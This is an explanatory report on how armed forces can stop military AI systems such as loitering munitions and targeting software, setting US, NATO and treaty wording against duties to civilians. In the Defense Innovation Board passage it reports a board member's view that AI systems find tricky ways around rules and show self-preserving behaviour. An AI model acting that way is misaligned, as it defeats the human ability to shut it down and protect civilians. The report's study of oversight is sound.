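# Deactivating Military AI and Redress for the Civilians It Harms

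## Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the ways to stop them

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgement, such as sorting satellite pictures, planning repairs or choosing what to bomb. Under official guidance in the United States and NATO, armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The guidance contains far less about the people a system has already killed or injured, even though a fault may first be noticed when a civilian is killed.

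### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The crew decides to launch the drone, and its sensor determines which radar it hits. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, as A News, a Turkish news channel, points out in a report on the treaty talks. They increasingly do, though. Russia's V2U, in service since February 2025, reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets where its operators cannot reach it by radio.

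A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, and people then decide what to do. One example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. US forces reportedly used it with Anthropic's language model Claude in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Maven's role as identifying priority targets and helping to select munitions. Such systems only display their suggestions on a screen, and an officer can in principle always refuse them. However, Human Rights Watch warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong.

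An operator may still be able to stop an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without waiting for the operator. The Pentagon calls these weapons "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

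The same aircraft can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on choices about its design and operating procedures. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can fly a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous.

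Diplomats in Geneva have been working towards a similar international definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, also defines these weapons by whether they can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. In a United Nations machine transcript of the talks, the chair explains that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people specify the category of target but the weapon determines which objects within that category to attack.

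### Civilians, and when the law allows their deaths

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict and has not joined a spontaneous rising against an invader. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, but they remain civilians. "Non-combatant" is a looser and wider term. It covers civilians, military medics and chaplains, and many writers extend it to soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered.

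Objects are similarly divided into military objectives and everything else. Some, such as tanks and military radars, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to ordinary service before the strike. Because an object's status can change in this way, the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. It claims this would significantly reduce the risk of hitting something civilian, not eliminate it.

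Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, govern attacks. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

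The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Compliance depends on what a reasonable commander could expect before the attack, so the number of people killed does not by itself show whether the attack was proportionate.

Under the principle of precautions, people who plan and carry out attacks must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

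IHL forbids aiming at civilians, but it does not forbid every attack in which civilians die. For example, a commander might strike a military radar vehicle parked beside a road and kill the driver of a passing lorry. The attack would very probably be lawful if the radar was guiding missiles against the commander's aircraft and he had checked the road and expected little traffic. It would very probably be unlawful if the radar was a minor one and he struck it without checking the road, while a whole town was driving home.

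If the weapon hits the lorry because its software mistook it for the radar vehicle, the soldiers will normally not have committed a war crime, provided the mistake was honest and reasonable. Lawyers disagree over whether the state has still broken the rule of distinction, and much depends on whether its forces did everything feasible to check the target. Conversely, Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who uses a capability whose effects he cannot anticipate breaks the rules even if, by luck, no civilian is hurt.

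Whether an attack was lawful matters to victims because a legal right to reparation generally depends on a breach. The family of a driver killed beside a lawfully chosen target has, as a rule, no claim under international humanitarian law, but it may have one if the attack was reckless, even though its loss is the same.

### Five kinds of document

A demand that people be able to switch a system off can appear in several kinds of text, and its force depends on which.

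The weakest kind of rule is a list of ethical principles that an institution adopts for itself. The US Department of Defense adopted five for AI in February 2020, and the one on "governable" systems requires the ability to disengage or deactivate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the five principles were not sufficient to implement responsible AI across development, purchasing and operations. That seems right, because an engineer who reads that a system must be "governable" still does not know how quickly it has to stop, or on whose order.

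A binding directive is an order inside a government. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the leading example. It requires approval from three senior officials before most new autonomous weapons enter formal development, and from three again before fielding. It also requires any AI in these weapons to be consistent with the five ethical principles, which gives the principles more force for weapons than they have alone. But the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading it excludes software that only suggests targets.

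Outsiders also cannot rely on a directive staying the same. In June 2026 the president ordered an update of this one within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The department does not appear to have published the new version.

Military doctrine is the body of teaching on how forces should fight. Commanders follow it but apply it with judgement. Directive 3000.09 calls for doctrine, training and tactics for each system, and one would expect these to cover who watches the screen and who may order an abort.

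A political declaration is a joint promise by governments that has no legal force. Examples are the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the Paris Declaration on human control of weapons. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that such declarations have raised awareness, but objects that their abstract talk of "responsibility" risks obscuring states' existing duties under international law.

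The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, the relevant treaty for new weapons, binds the states that join it. Its protocols include rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none covers autonomous weapons. The expert group that drew up the *Rolling text* adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains agreed "elements of an instrument", worded so as not to prejudge whether the instrument will be a treaty. In November, A News reports, the conference gave the experts two more years and left that question open. For now, the elements have no binding force of their own.

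### Six ways to stop a system

"Stop", "abort", "override" and "switch off" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. A single hypothetical case is enough to show the differences.

An army launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. It is set to attack radar vehicles inside a certain zone for the next forty minutes. It uses a camera and recognises shapes, unlike the Harpy, which finds radars by their signals. Twelve minutes in, a civilian lorry comes down the road with a water tank and a folded crane on its back. The software labels it a radar vehicle, and the munition turns towards it, twenty seconds from impact. An operator is watching the video over a radio link.

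| Way of stopping | What it means | This lorry | The explosive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the attack | A commander calls the attack off | Safe if the order comes before launch, or reaches the munition in time | Still in store if the order comes before launch; otherwise it depends on how the flight ends |
| Overriding an output | A person rejects or corrects one result of the software, which goes on running | Safe if the munition accepts corrections in flight | Live, in the air and still hunting |
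| Disengaging | The munition breaks off its attack but stays switched on | Safe, at least for the moment | Live, in the air and still hunting |
| Deactivating | A person switches off the munition, or the function at fault | Safe if the command comes early enough | On the ground, and possibly live |
| Self-deactivation or self-destruction | A built-in mechanism makes the munition inert, or blows it up, after a set time or event | Safe only by lucky timing | Self-deactivation leaves it lying there, unable to fire as designed; self-destruction uses it up |
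| Withdrawal from service | The armed force stops using this type of munition | Not safe | In the depots |

CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the target. The munition must find, track and identify a target, then choose when to attack and steer itself to it. Most of the differences in the table come from the step at which each method intervenes.

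Cancelling an attack means deciding that it should not go ahead. Before launch, that decision is enough to stop the attack, but nobody yet knows about the lorry. After launch, a commander's order to cancel has no effect until someone disengages or deactivates the munition. International humanitarian law places the duty to cancel on people, but whether they can carry it out in twenty seconds depends on how the weapon is engineered.

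Overriding and disengaging look the same from the ground, because the munition pulls away in both cases, but they affect the software differently. An operator who overrides the output changes the lorry's label from "radar vehicle" to something harmless, and the munition will then leave that lorry alone if it was designed to store such corrections. Disengaging changes only the munition's flight, so the wrong label may remain and the munition may attack the same lorry on its next circuit. Neither act repairs the fault that made the software confuse water tanks with radars, so the next lorry with a crane is also in danger during the twenty-eight minutes the munition has left.

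Deactivating a munition prevents it from attacking another target, but the munition keeps moving after it loses power. If the operator cuts everything two seconds before impact, it may still hit the lorry it was attacking, perhaps without exploding. Steering it away would have served the driver better. Disengaging is therefore often better for the lorry under attack, while deactivating is often better for the lorries behind it. Designers can reduce this conflict by letting operators switch off one function at a time. Directive 3000.09 calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate "system functions", and an operator who could turn off only the target recognition might fly the munition by hand to empty ground. Without that option, a deactivated munition comes down wherever it happens to be, and its warhead remains a danger to anyone who finds the wreck unless the shutdown also makes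 the fuze safe.

The advantage of the built-in mechanisms is that they need no operator, so they still work when the radio link has failed and the crew has fled. But this munition's timer runs for forty minutes, and the lorry arrived at minute twelve. A timer does little for the person under attack, but it protects the farmer who crosses the field the next week. It protects him better if the mechanism destroys the munition instead of disabling it, provided nobody is underneath at the time. In landmine law, self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs down permanently, which leaves the explosive in place.

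Some built-in limits take effect sooner. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area should end it or request further input from the operator. This would protect a lorry outside that area, but the lorry in this case is inside it.

Withdrawing a system from service is slow and happens far from the battlefield. An inquiry finds the fault, headquarters grounds every system of that type, and civilians are safer in later strikes. Human Rights Watch does not accept this as a sufficient safeguard for systems fielded too early, because it lets armed forces test them on real people. An army can ground its own drones, but under the June 2026 memorandum a company that supplies an AI model to the US military cannot withdraw it on its own decision, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced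 AI’ into military hands*.

Most of the six ways to stop a system are of little use with decision-support software. Suppose the lorry is on a list of suggested targets and an officer is about to approve a missile strike on it. Almost the only way to prevent the strike is to override the output, which here just means removing the lorry from the list. Switching off the software after the missile has been launched has no effect on the missile.

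If the twenty seconds run out and the driver dies, the army may then deactivate all its systems. That may save other drivers, but it leaves his family no better off. The family needs redress, which means everything done to put right a harm to a victim, including investigation, apology, payment, medical care and repair. Armed forces have promised in writing to be able to stop their systems. How does that duty compare, in its wording, legal force and results, with whatever they owe to the people those systems have already harmed?

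## Deactivation as an ethical principle of armed forces

The American promise to be able to stop a military AI system rests on the one-sentence "governable" principle, the last of five principles that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. An advisory board had written two earlier versions in October 2019, and allied governments later borrowed much of the adopted version.

### From the board's draft to the adopted text

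The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technologists then chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the Pentagon's leaders non-binding advice. The Pentagon had asked it for principles for AI in combat and in everyday work such as maintenance. Over 15 months, the board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to its *AI Principles*. It started with 25 draft principles and kept five, Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports.

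Under the draft that the board brought to its October meeting, AI systems should be able to detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Read strictly, this wording means that the AI system itself would do the disengaging. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* took it as a call for systems that diagnose their own faults, which it considered beyond existing AI.

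Board member Danny Hillis, co-founder of the technology company Applied Invention, wanted the sentence to mention humans. His colleague Milo Medin, a Google vice president, told reporters that the draft already allowed a person to switch a system off, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Hillis, who had built AI systems himself, told the board that they evolve behaviour their designer can hardly predict and find "very tricky ways around the rules". He said some of that behaviour was "kind of self-preserving", which he considered one of the most dangerous things about them. It would be unwise to rely on such a program to shut itself down.

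The board rewrote the clause during the meeting to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The automatic part need not be AI. Medin suggested ordinary software with fixed rules that monitors the AI, or a hardware cut-out that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compares this to the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which stopped the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way. Michael McQuade of Carnegie Mellon University, another board member, said the wording was neutral on whether a human, a simple automatic system or another AI should control the switch. The clause now included the word "human", as Hillis had wanted, but the "or" made human control optional, so a cut-out that no person could operate would have satisfied the board.

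The Department of Defense adopted its own version four months later. It promised to design AI capabilities that could detect and avoid "unintended consequences", and called for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Its announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, describes the principles as based on the board's recommendations and gives no reason for the changes.

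The department's wording drops the board's phrase "human or automated", so it is again unclear whether the department or the machine has the ability to deactivate the system. A switch that only a person can press would comply, though it is useless when the enemy jams the radio. An automatic cut-out would also comply, even if an operator could not trigger it when he sees something its rules do not cover. The board's wording permitted both of these too, so the change made the principle less clear without removing a requirement.

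Replacing "harm" with "consequences" makes the clause technically broader, since harm is one kind of consequence, but also vaguer. An engineer told to detect consequences could start with a log of software errors instead of asking who might get hurt, as detecting harm requires. The department also cut "harm" from the "equitable" principle, so the word appears nowhere in the five adopted principles. The board's version of that principle had warned of bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons", but the department promised only to minimise "unintended bias".

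Another deletion may matter more to victims. Under the board's "responsible" principle, people remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems. The department kept the first three and dropped outcomes. The board had thought outcomes worth listing separately, though a lawyer could argue that responsibility for using a weapon includes responsibility for what it does.

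The loss of "escalatory" matters less. Escalatory behaviour is conduct that could push a crisis towards war, as when a patrol drone locks its targeting radar onto a foreign aircraft without orders. The board had written "escalatory or other", so the deletion left the trigger as broad as before but removed a hint to engineers about what to test for.

The adopted text is firmer in one respect. The Defense Innovation Board proposed a goal for the department to set, whereas the department wrote that it "will" design systems this way. The board did not intend its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", and in a longer supporting document it accepted that some principles may override others, depending on context.

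### What the sentence requires

Complying takes little. In one example, a loitering munition has mistaken a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle and will hit it in twenty seconds.

The principle requires the department to build in a way to stop the munition, but it does not specify who must be able to use it. The switch could go to the operator watching the video, his commander, or an engineer on another continent. Any of these would satisfy the principle, although only the operator is likely to be able to help the driver.

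The principle applies when a deployed system "demonstrates" unintended behaviour. On a strict reading, suspicion is not enough, so a report that a similar munition failed last month would not count until this one also fails. A person or device must then recognise the failure. If the operator also mistakes the folded crane for a radar, he will think the munition is working as intended.

The "governable" principle requires armed forces to be able to deactivate a system, but not to do so when the trigger is met. If the operator recognises the lorry and does nothing, he breaks the law of armed conflict, which requires him to call off the attack. But nobody breaches the principle, because the munition has a working off switch.

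The principle sets no time limit either. A shutdown command complies whether it takes a second or a minute to arrive, though after a minute the driver is dead. It also does not cover what happens after the shutdown, such as whether the army may switch the same software back on before anyone has found the fault.

Some of this vagueness is defensible, because the same sentence covers missiles and maintenance software, and no single deadline would suit both. Its drafters could reasonably expect engineers and programme offices to fill in the details for each system.

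The word "unintended" is harder to defend as a protection for civilians, because it refers to the military's intentions. If a commander sends the munition against a radar parked beside a block of flats, and it destroys the radar and kills a family on the ground floor, the munition has behaved as intended. Whether or not the attack was lawful, the family's deaths do not call for deactivation. The same goes for a system whose commanders knew in advance that it would sometimes pick the wrong target and accepted that rate of error, since its mistakes are arguably part of its intended behaviour.

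One could object that the deaths in the flats are still "unintended consequences", since the commander foresaw them without wanting them. The doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy makes this distinction between foreseen side effects and harm that someone aims at. The objection has some force for the first half of the sentence, about detecting and avoiding consequences, but not for the second half, where the trigger is the system's behaviour and not its effects.

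A commander can switch off a system that is working perfectly, whether out of caution, out of pity or because the law requires it, but the principle itself gives no reason to do so.

### How allies and summits worded it

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its first AI strategy in October 2021 and kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024. Its "governability" principle follows the American one closely but adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". NATO also asks for the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". Because these steps are only examples, an ally could respond to a fault with a milder one, such as restricting the software to giving advice. A warship whose missile defence has started to misidentify some aircraft may be safer with a restricted system than with none.

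The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon official, said the declaration "builds on" the department's work on ethical principles. The first version asked states to design military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate it, much as the Pentagon had promised. The November 2023 version instead asks for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and lists disengaging or deactivating a system as one example of how to respond. A state could therefore endorse that version and field a weapon with no off switch, provided it had another safeguard it considered appropriate.

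Unlike the Pentagon's principles, the five that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in June 2022 do not mention deactivation. One requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. That could include an off switch, and it has the advantage of applying whether or not anything unintended has happened. Another keeps the reference to harm that the Pentagon dropped, requiring those responsible to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended "biases or harms". In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules, JSP 936, which its staff must follow. These require each part of the defence establishment to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

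The REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, have produced looser texts. About sixty states, including the United States, backed the Blueprint for Action at Seoul in September 2024. It calls for human involvement and for safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences, but does not require an off switch. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present reportedly endorsed the next text, Pathways to Action. The United States and China did not endorse it. The text reportedly includes human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

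| Text | Wording on stopping a system | Trigger | Human or automatic | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, draft, October 2019 | "Disengage or deactivate" | Unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Unclear | No, advice only |
| Defense Innovation Board, amended, October 2019 | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Either | No, advice only |
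| US Department of Defense, February 2020 | "Ability to disengage or deactivate" | Unintended behaviour | Not stated | Department policy, not law |
| NATO, 2021, kept in 2024 | Ability to take steps "such as" deactivation | Unintended behaviour | Not stated | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Unintended behaviour | Not stated | No |
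| UK principles, 2022 | None; defined means of human control | None | Human | Policy; JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | None; "appropriate safeguards" | None for stopping a system | Not stated | No |

The only trigger for stopping a system in any of these texts is unintended behaviour, so a civilian's death is not a trigger in its own right.

### From principle to worksheet

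The Pentagon tried to supply the missing detail. In November 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms for the armed forces, issued guidelines for its own AI projects. They consist largely of questions that a team must answer while planning, building and deploying a system. Before development starts, the team must have a process for rolling the system back if it goes wrong. This is more demanding than an off switch, because a unit that rolls back needs an older way of doing the job that still works and people who remember how to use it.

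The department's central AI office followed in 2023 with the Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary online set of assessments and worksheets for project teams. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI was still presenting it in September 2025. His slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), show that users can save and share their progress and export the result as a PDF. They also list the conditions the work faced, including workforce gaps and the "nascency of alignment tradecraft and testing". Methods for checking that an AI system does what its makers want were still new, which is a serious weakness for a principle under which unintended behaviour triggers deactivation.

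In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review that measured AI projects against six "tenets" from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets grew out of the ethical principles and encourage real-time monitoring. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 under way. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

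Ten answers are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Still, the answer about monitoring matters for deactivation, because nobody will switch off a system over a fault if they aren't checking for it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction, though the people building these tools understood them to be important.

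As of February 2026 the Responsible AI Division, the office meant to help them, had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete by April. The working council meant to coordinate these efforts did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had no shortage of leading officials but too little clarity about "who is responsible for what".

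### Whether the US principles still stand

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the government now calls the Department of War, signed a new AI strategy that does not mention the five ethical principles. Defense One (2026) noted that it "omits any mention of ethical use of AI". The strategy does have a passage on "responsible AI" (Department of War, 2026), but Hegseth redefined the phrase to mean that the department should avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses.

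Hegseth left the principles in place but weakened their position. He told the department's chief AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The ethical principles are department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive a requirement that rests on them alone. It is not publicly known whether the board has done so.

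The strategy is compatible with an off switch. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Both positions make a working switch more valuable, because a force that accepts imperfect systems will see more unintended behaviour, and one that changes models this often has little time to test whether each new model stops on command.

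The president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security came closer to the old language. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one of the memorandum's four pillars, "assurance", requires systems to be reliable, robust, and "steerable and controllable". This resembles "governable", but Edwards's summary doesn't mention disengaging or deactivating systems, or any condition that would require it. The memorandum is more specific about who may not disable a system. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to government, describes a guarantee that suppliers and adversaries cannot "disable, degrade, or modify" a system in the field unless the federal government knows and approves. According to the same summary, commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level.

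Observers disagree about whether the government is becoming more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Both can be right about the off switch. The government has shown a kind of caution by tightening its control of military AI against hackers and suppliers, but this does little for a civilian facing a weapon that the government has chosen to leave running.

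The best evidence that the principles survive is the GAO's review. A summary of it, Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, treats them as adopted by the department, alongside a 2026 strategy that puts speed first. The banner that now marks the department's web page announcing the principles as historical and possibly outdated is weak evidence that they have been dropped, because it looks like a standard notice for archived material. The principles therefore appear to be in force, but with few staff and no visible support from senior leaders. They could still change, because the June memorandum required new governance policies within 90 days and required agencies to update their guidance afterwards.

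Military planners, meanwhile, have written as if the basic ethical work had yet to be done. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its targeting doctrine that envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report on the document, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the armed forces do move to monitoring alone, the human's main remaining task will be to stop the machine, and the 2020 sentence on deactivation is quite ambiguous.

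### The charge of ethics-washing

"Ethics-washing" means publishing ethical principles to look responsible or to prevent binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger popularized the term in 2019, when he applied it to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped write.

Critics can find support for the charge in the Pentagon's own documents, such as the board's assurance that its principles would not restrict the department's capabilities. The board's supporting document lists public trust and better ties with universities and technology companies among the reasons to adopt principles. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2020, presented the principles partly as a way to win, saying that the nation that successfully implements them "will lead in AI for many years". Six years later, no law prevented the department's new leadership from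 writing a strategy without mentioning the principles.

The reply is that principles can be good publicity and still change what people do. The department's principles led to the Defense Innovation Unit's questions and the toolkit, and Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous weapons to meet them. The GAO could count the gaps only because the department had put its intentions in writing. Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, goes further, arguing that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

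Daniels's argument is convincing when applied to the off switch. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a warhead, and the next vehicle it attacks by mistake may belong to the army that launched it. Commanders therefore have their own reasons to want a switch that works, so it seems wrong to dismiss the "governable" principle as empty. But those reasons apply to malfunctions. If a system kills civilians while doing what its commanders want, neither military self-interest nor the principle gives anyone a reason to turn it off.

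## Deactivation as a weapons rule and in treaty talks

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, part of the law of armed conflict, can require attackers to call off an attack because of what it would do to civilians, even if the weapon has no fault. The Pentagon's "governable" principle, by contrast, gives no reason to stop a system that is working as intended.

### The duty to call off an attack

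Attackers must call off or pause an attack once any of three things "becomes apparent": the target is not a military objective, it has special protection (as a hospital does), or the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a commander sends a munition against a minor radar next to a block of flats that looks empty, then learns that forty people are sheltering inside. He must call off the attack if he can, even though the munition is working as designed.

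The protocol does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. Its drafters addressed the neighbouring duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but for this one they wrote only that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". The ICRC's 1987 commentary places the duty mainly on whoever is carrying out the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC also considers the duty part of customary law, which binds states outside the protocol. Under the customary rule, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

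These qualifications matter most when nobody is watching the weapon. If the loitering munition that mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle had no operator or video link, it would hit the lorry at minute twelve without anyone learning what the target was. On a literal reading of Article 57(2)(b), nothing "became apparent", so nobody broke the rule. If that were the whole of the law, an army could escape the duty to stop by leaving out the video link, which would be absurd for a rule meant to protect civilians.

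The other precautions in Article 57, including constant care to spare civilians, apply before launch, when the army decides whether to send a munition it can neither watch nor recall. States argued over how far these precautions reach at the final session of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, Norway's delegate said that constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change, so a judgement made before activation will not always be enough. If the law requires a later judgement, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon at that point.

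Finland replied that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where the threat arrives within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Both are right that the law cannot require every weapon to be recallable, since armies routinely and lawfully fire artillery shells that nobody can call back. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, roughly where someone aimed it, while a munition that searches for forty minutes may choose its target long after anyone last looked at the area. It seems reasonable to ask an army that uses such a munition either to keep someone watching or to confine it to so small an area and so short a time that what the commander knew at launch is still true at impact.

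Finland also suggested that the weapon's own software could abort the attack at any point. That would help the driver if the software recognised the crane on his lorry, but the attack began because the software had failed to recognise it. A munition that can abort its own attack also does not relieve the commander of his duty, since humanitarian law places obligations on states and people.

At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September, Pakistan's delegate gave what is probably the best answer to this. He said that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If care is enough, a diligent commander has met his duty "whatever the system was capable of doing".

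### Mines that must switch themselves off

In Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1996, states agreed on numerical standards for how reliably mines scattered from aircraft or fired from artillery must deactivate. These standards are a fair precedent for military AI because a mine goes off without anyone deciding at that moment whom it will hit.

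The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. If all 1,000 remain, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them.

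Unlike the word "governable", these figures are specific enough for an engineer to test a mine against. But they are design standards, so they specify how the mine must be built, not how it will perform in mud or frost. States could also delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years after the protocol took effect. The figures do not apply to anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and must stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were laid.

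Like the munition's timer, these mechanisms do not protect people who arrive before deactivation, such as a child who steps on a mine on the third day. Most states later decided that timers were not enough. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon has written part of the duty to stop into its design rules for weapons. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required testing to show that a weapon breaks off an engagement or requests operator input if the engagement runs past the intended time. The 2023 revision added the intended area and other operational limits. The commander sets these limits, so they do not protect a lorry that appears within them.

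The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, that show them the state of the system, and that give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. This goes further than the ethical principle, which a switch that only the manufacturer understands would satisfy. But the directive sets no time limit, so a clear procedure could still take too long.

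The directive comes closest to setting a standard of speed when it defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. This standard is sensible because it depends on the harm rather than a fixed number of seconds. However, the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. An army could field the munition without a video link as long as it passed the senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive in cases of urgent military need.

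Another of the directive's definitions, that of "unintended engagements", partly fixes a weakness in the ethical principles, under which civilian deaths do not count if the system behaved as intended. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, so excessive harm to civilians is unintended even if the munition hit the radar it was aimed at. But the designers' duty is to minimise the chance of failures that could lead to such engagements, so a weapon that works properly and kills too many people may fall outside it.

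On 5 June 2026, the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The update must take account of AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, and his memorandum told the department to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September and no new version is public, so the 2023 text is still the one that outsiders can hold the department to.

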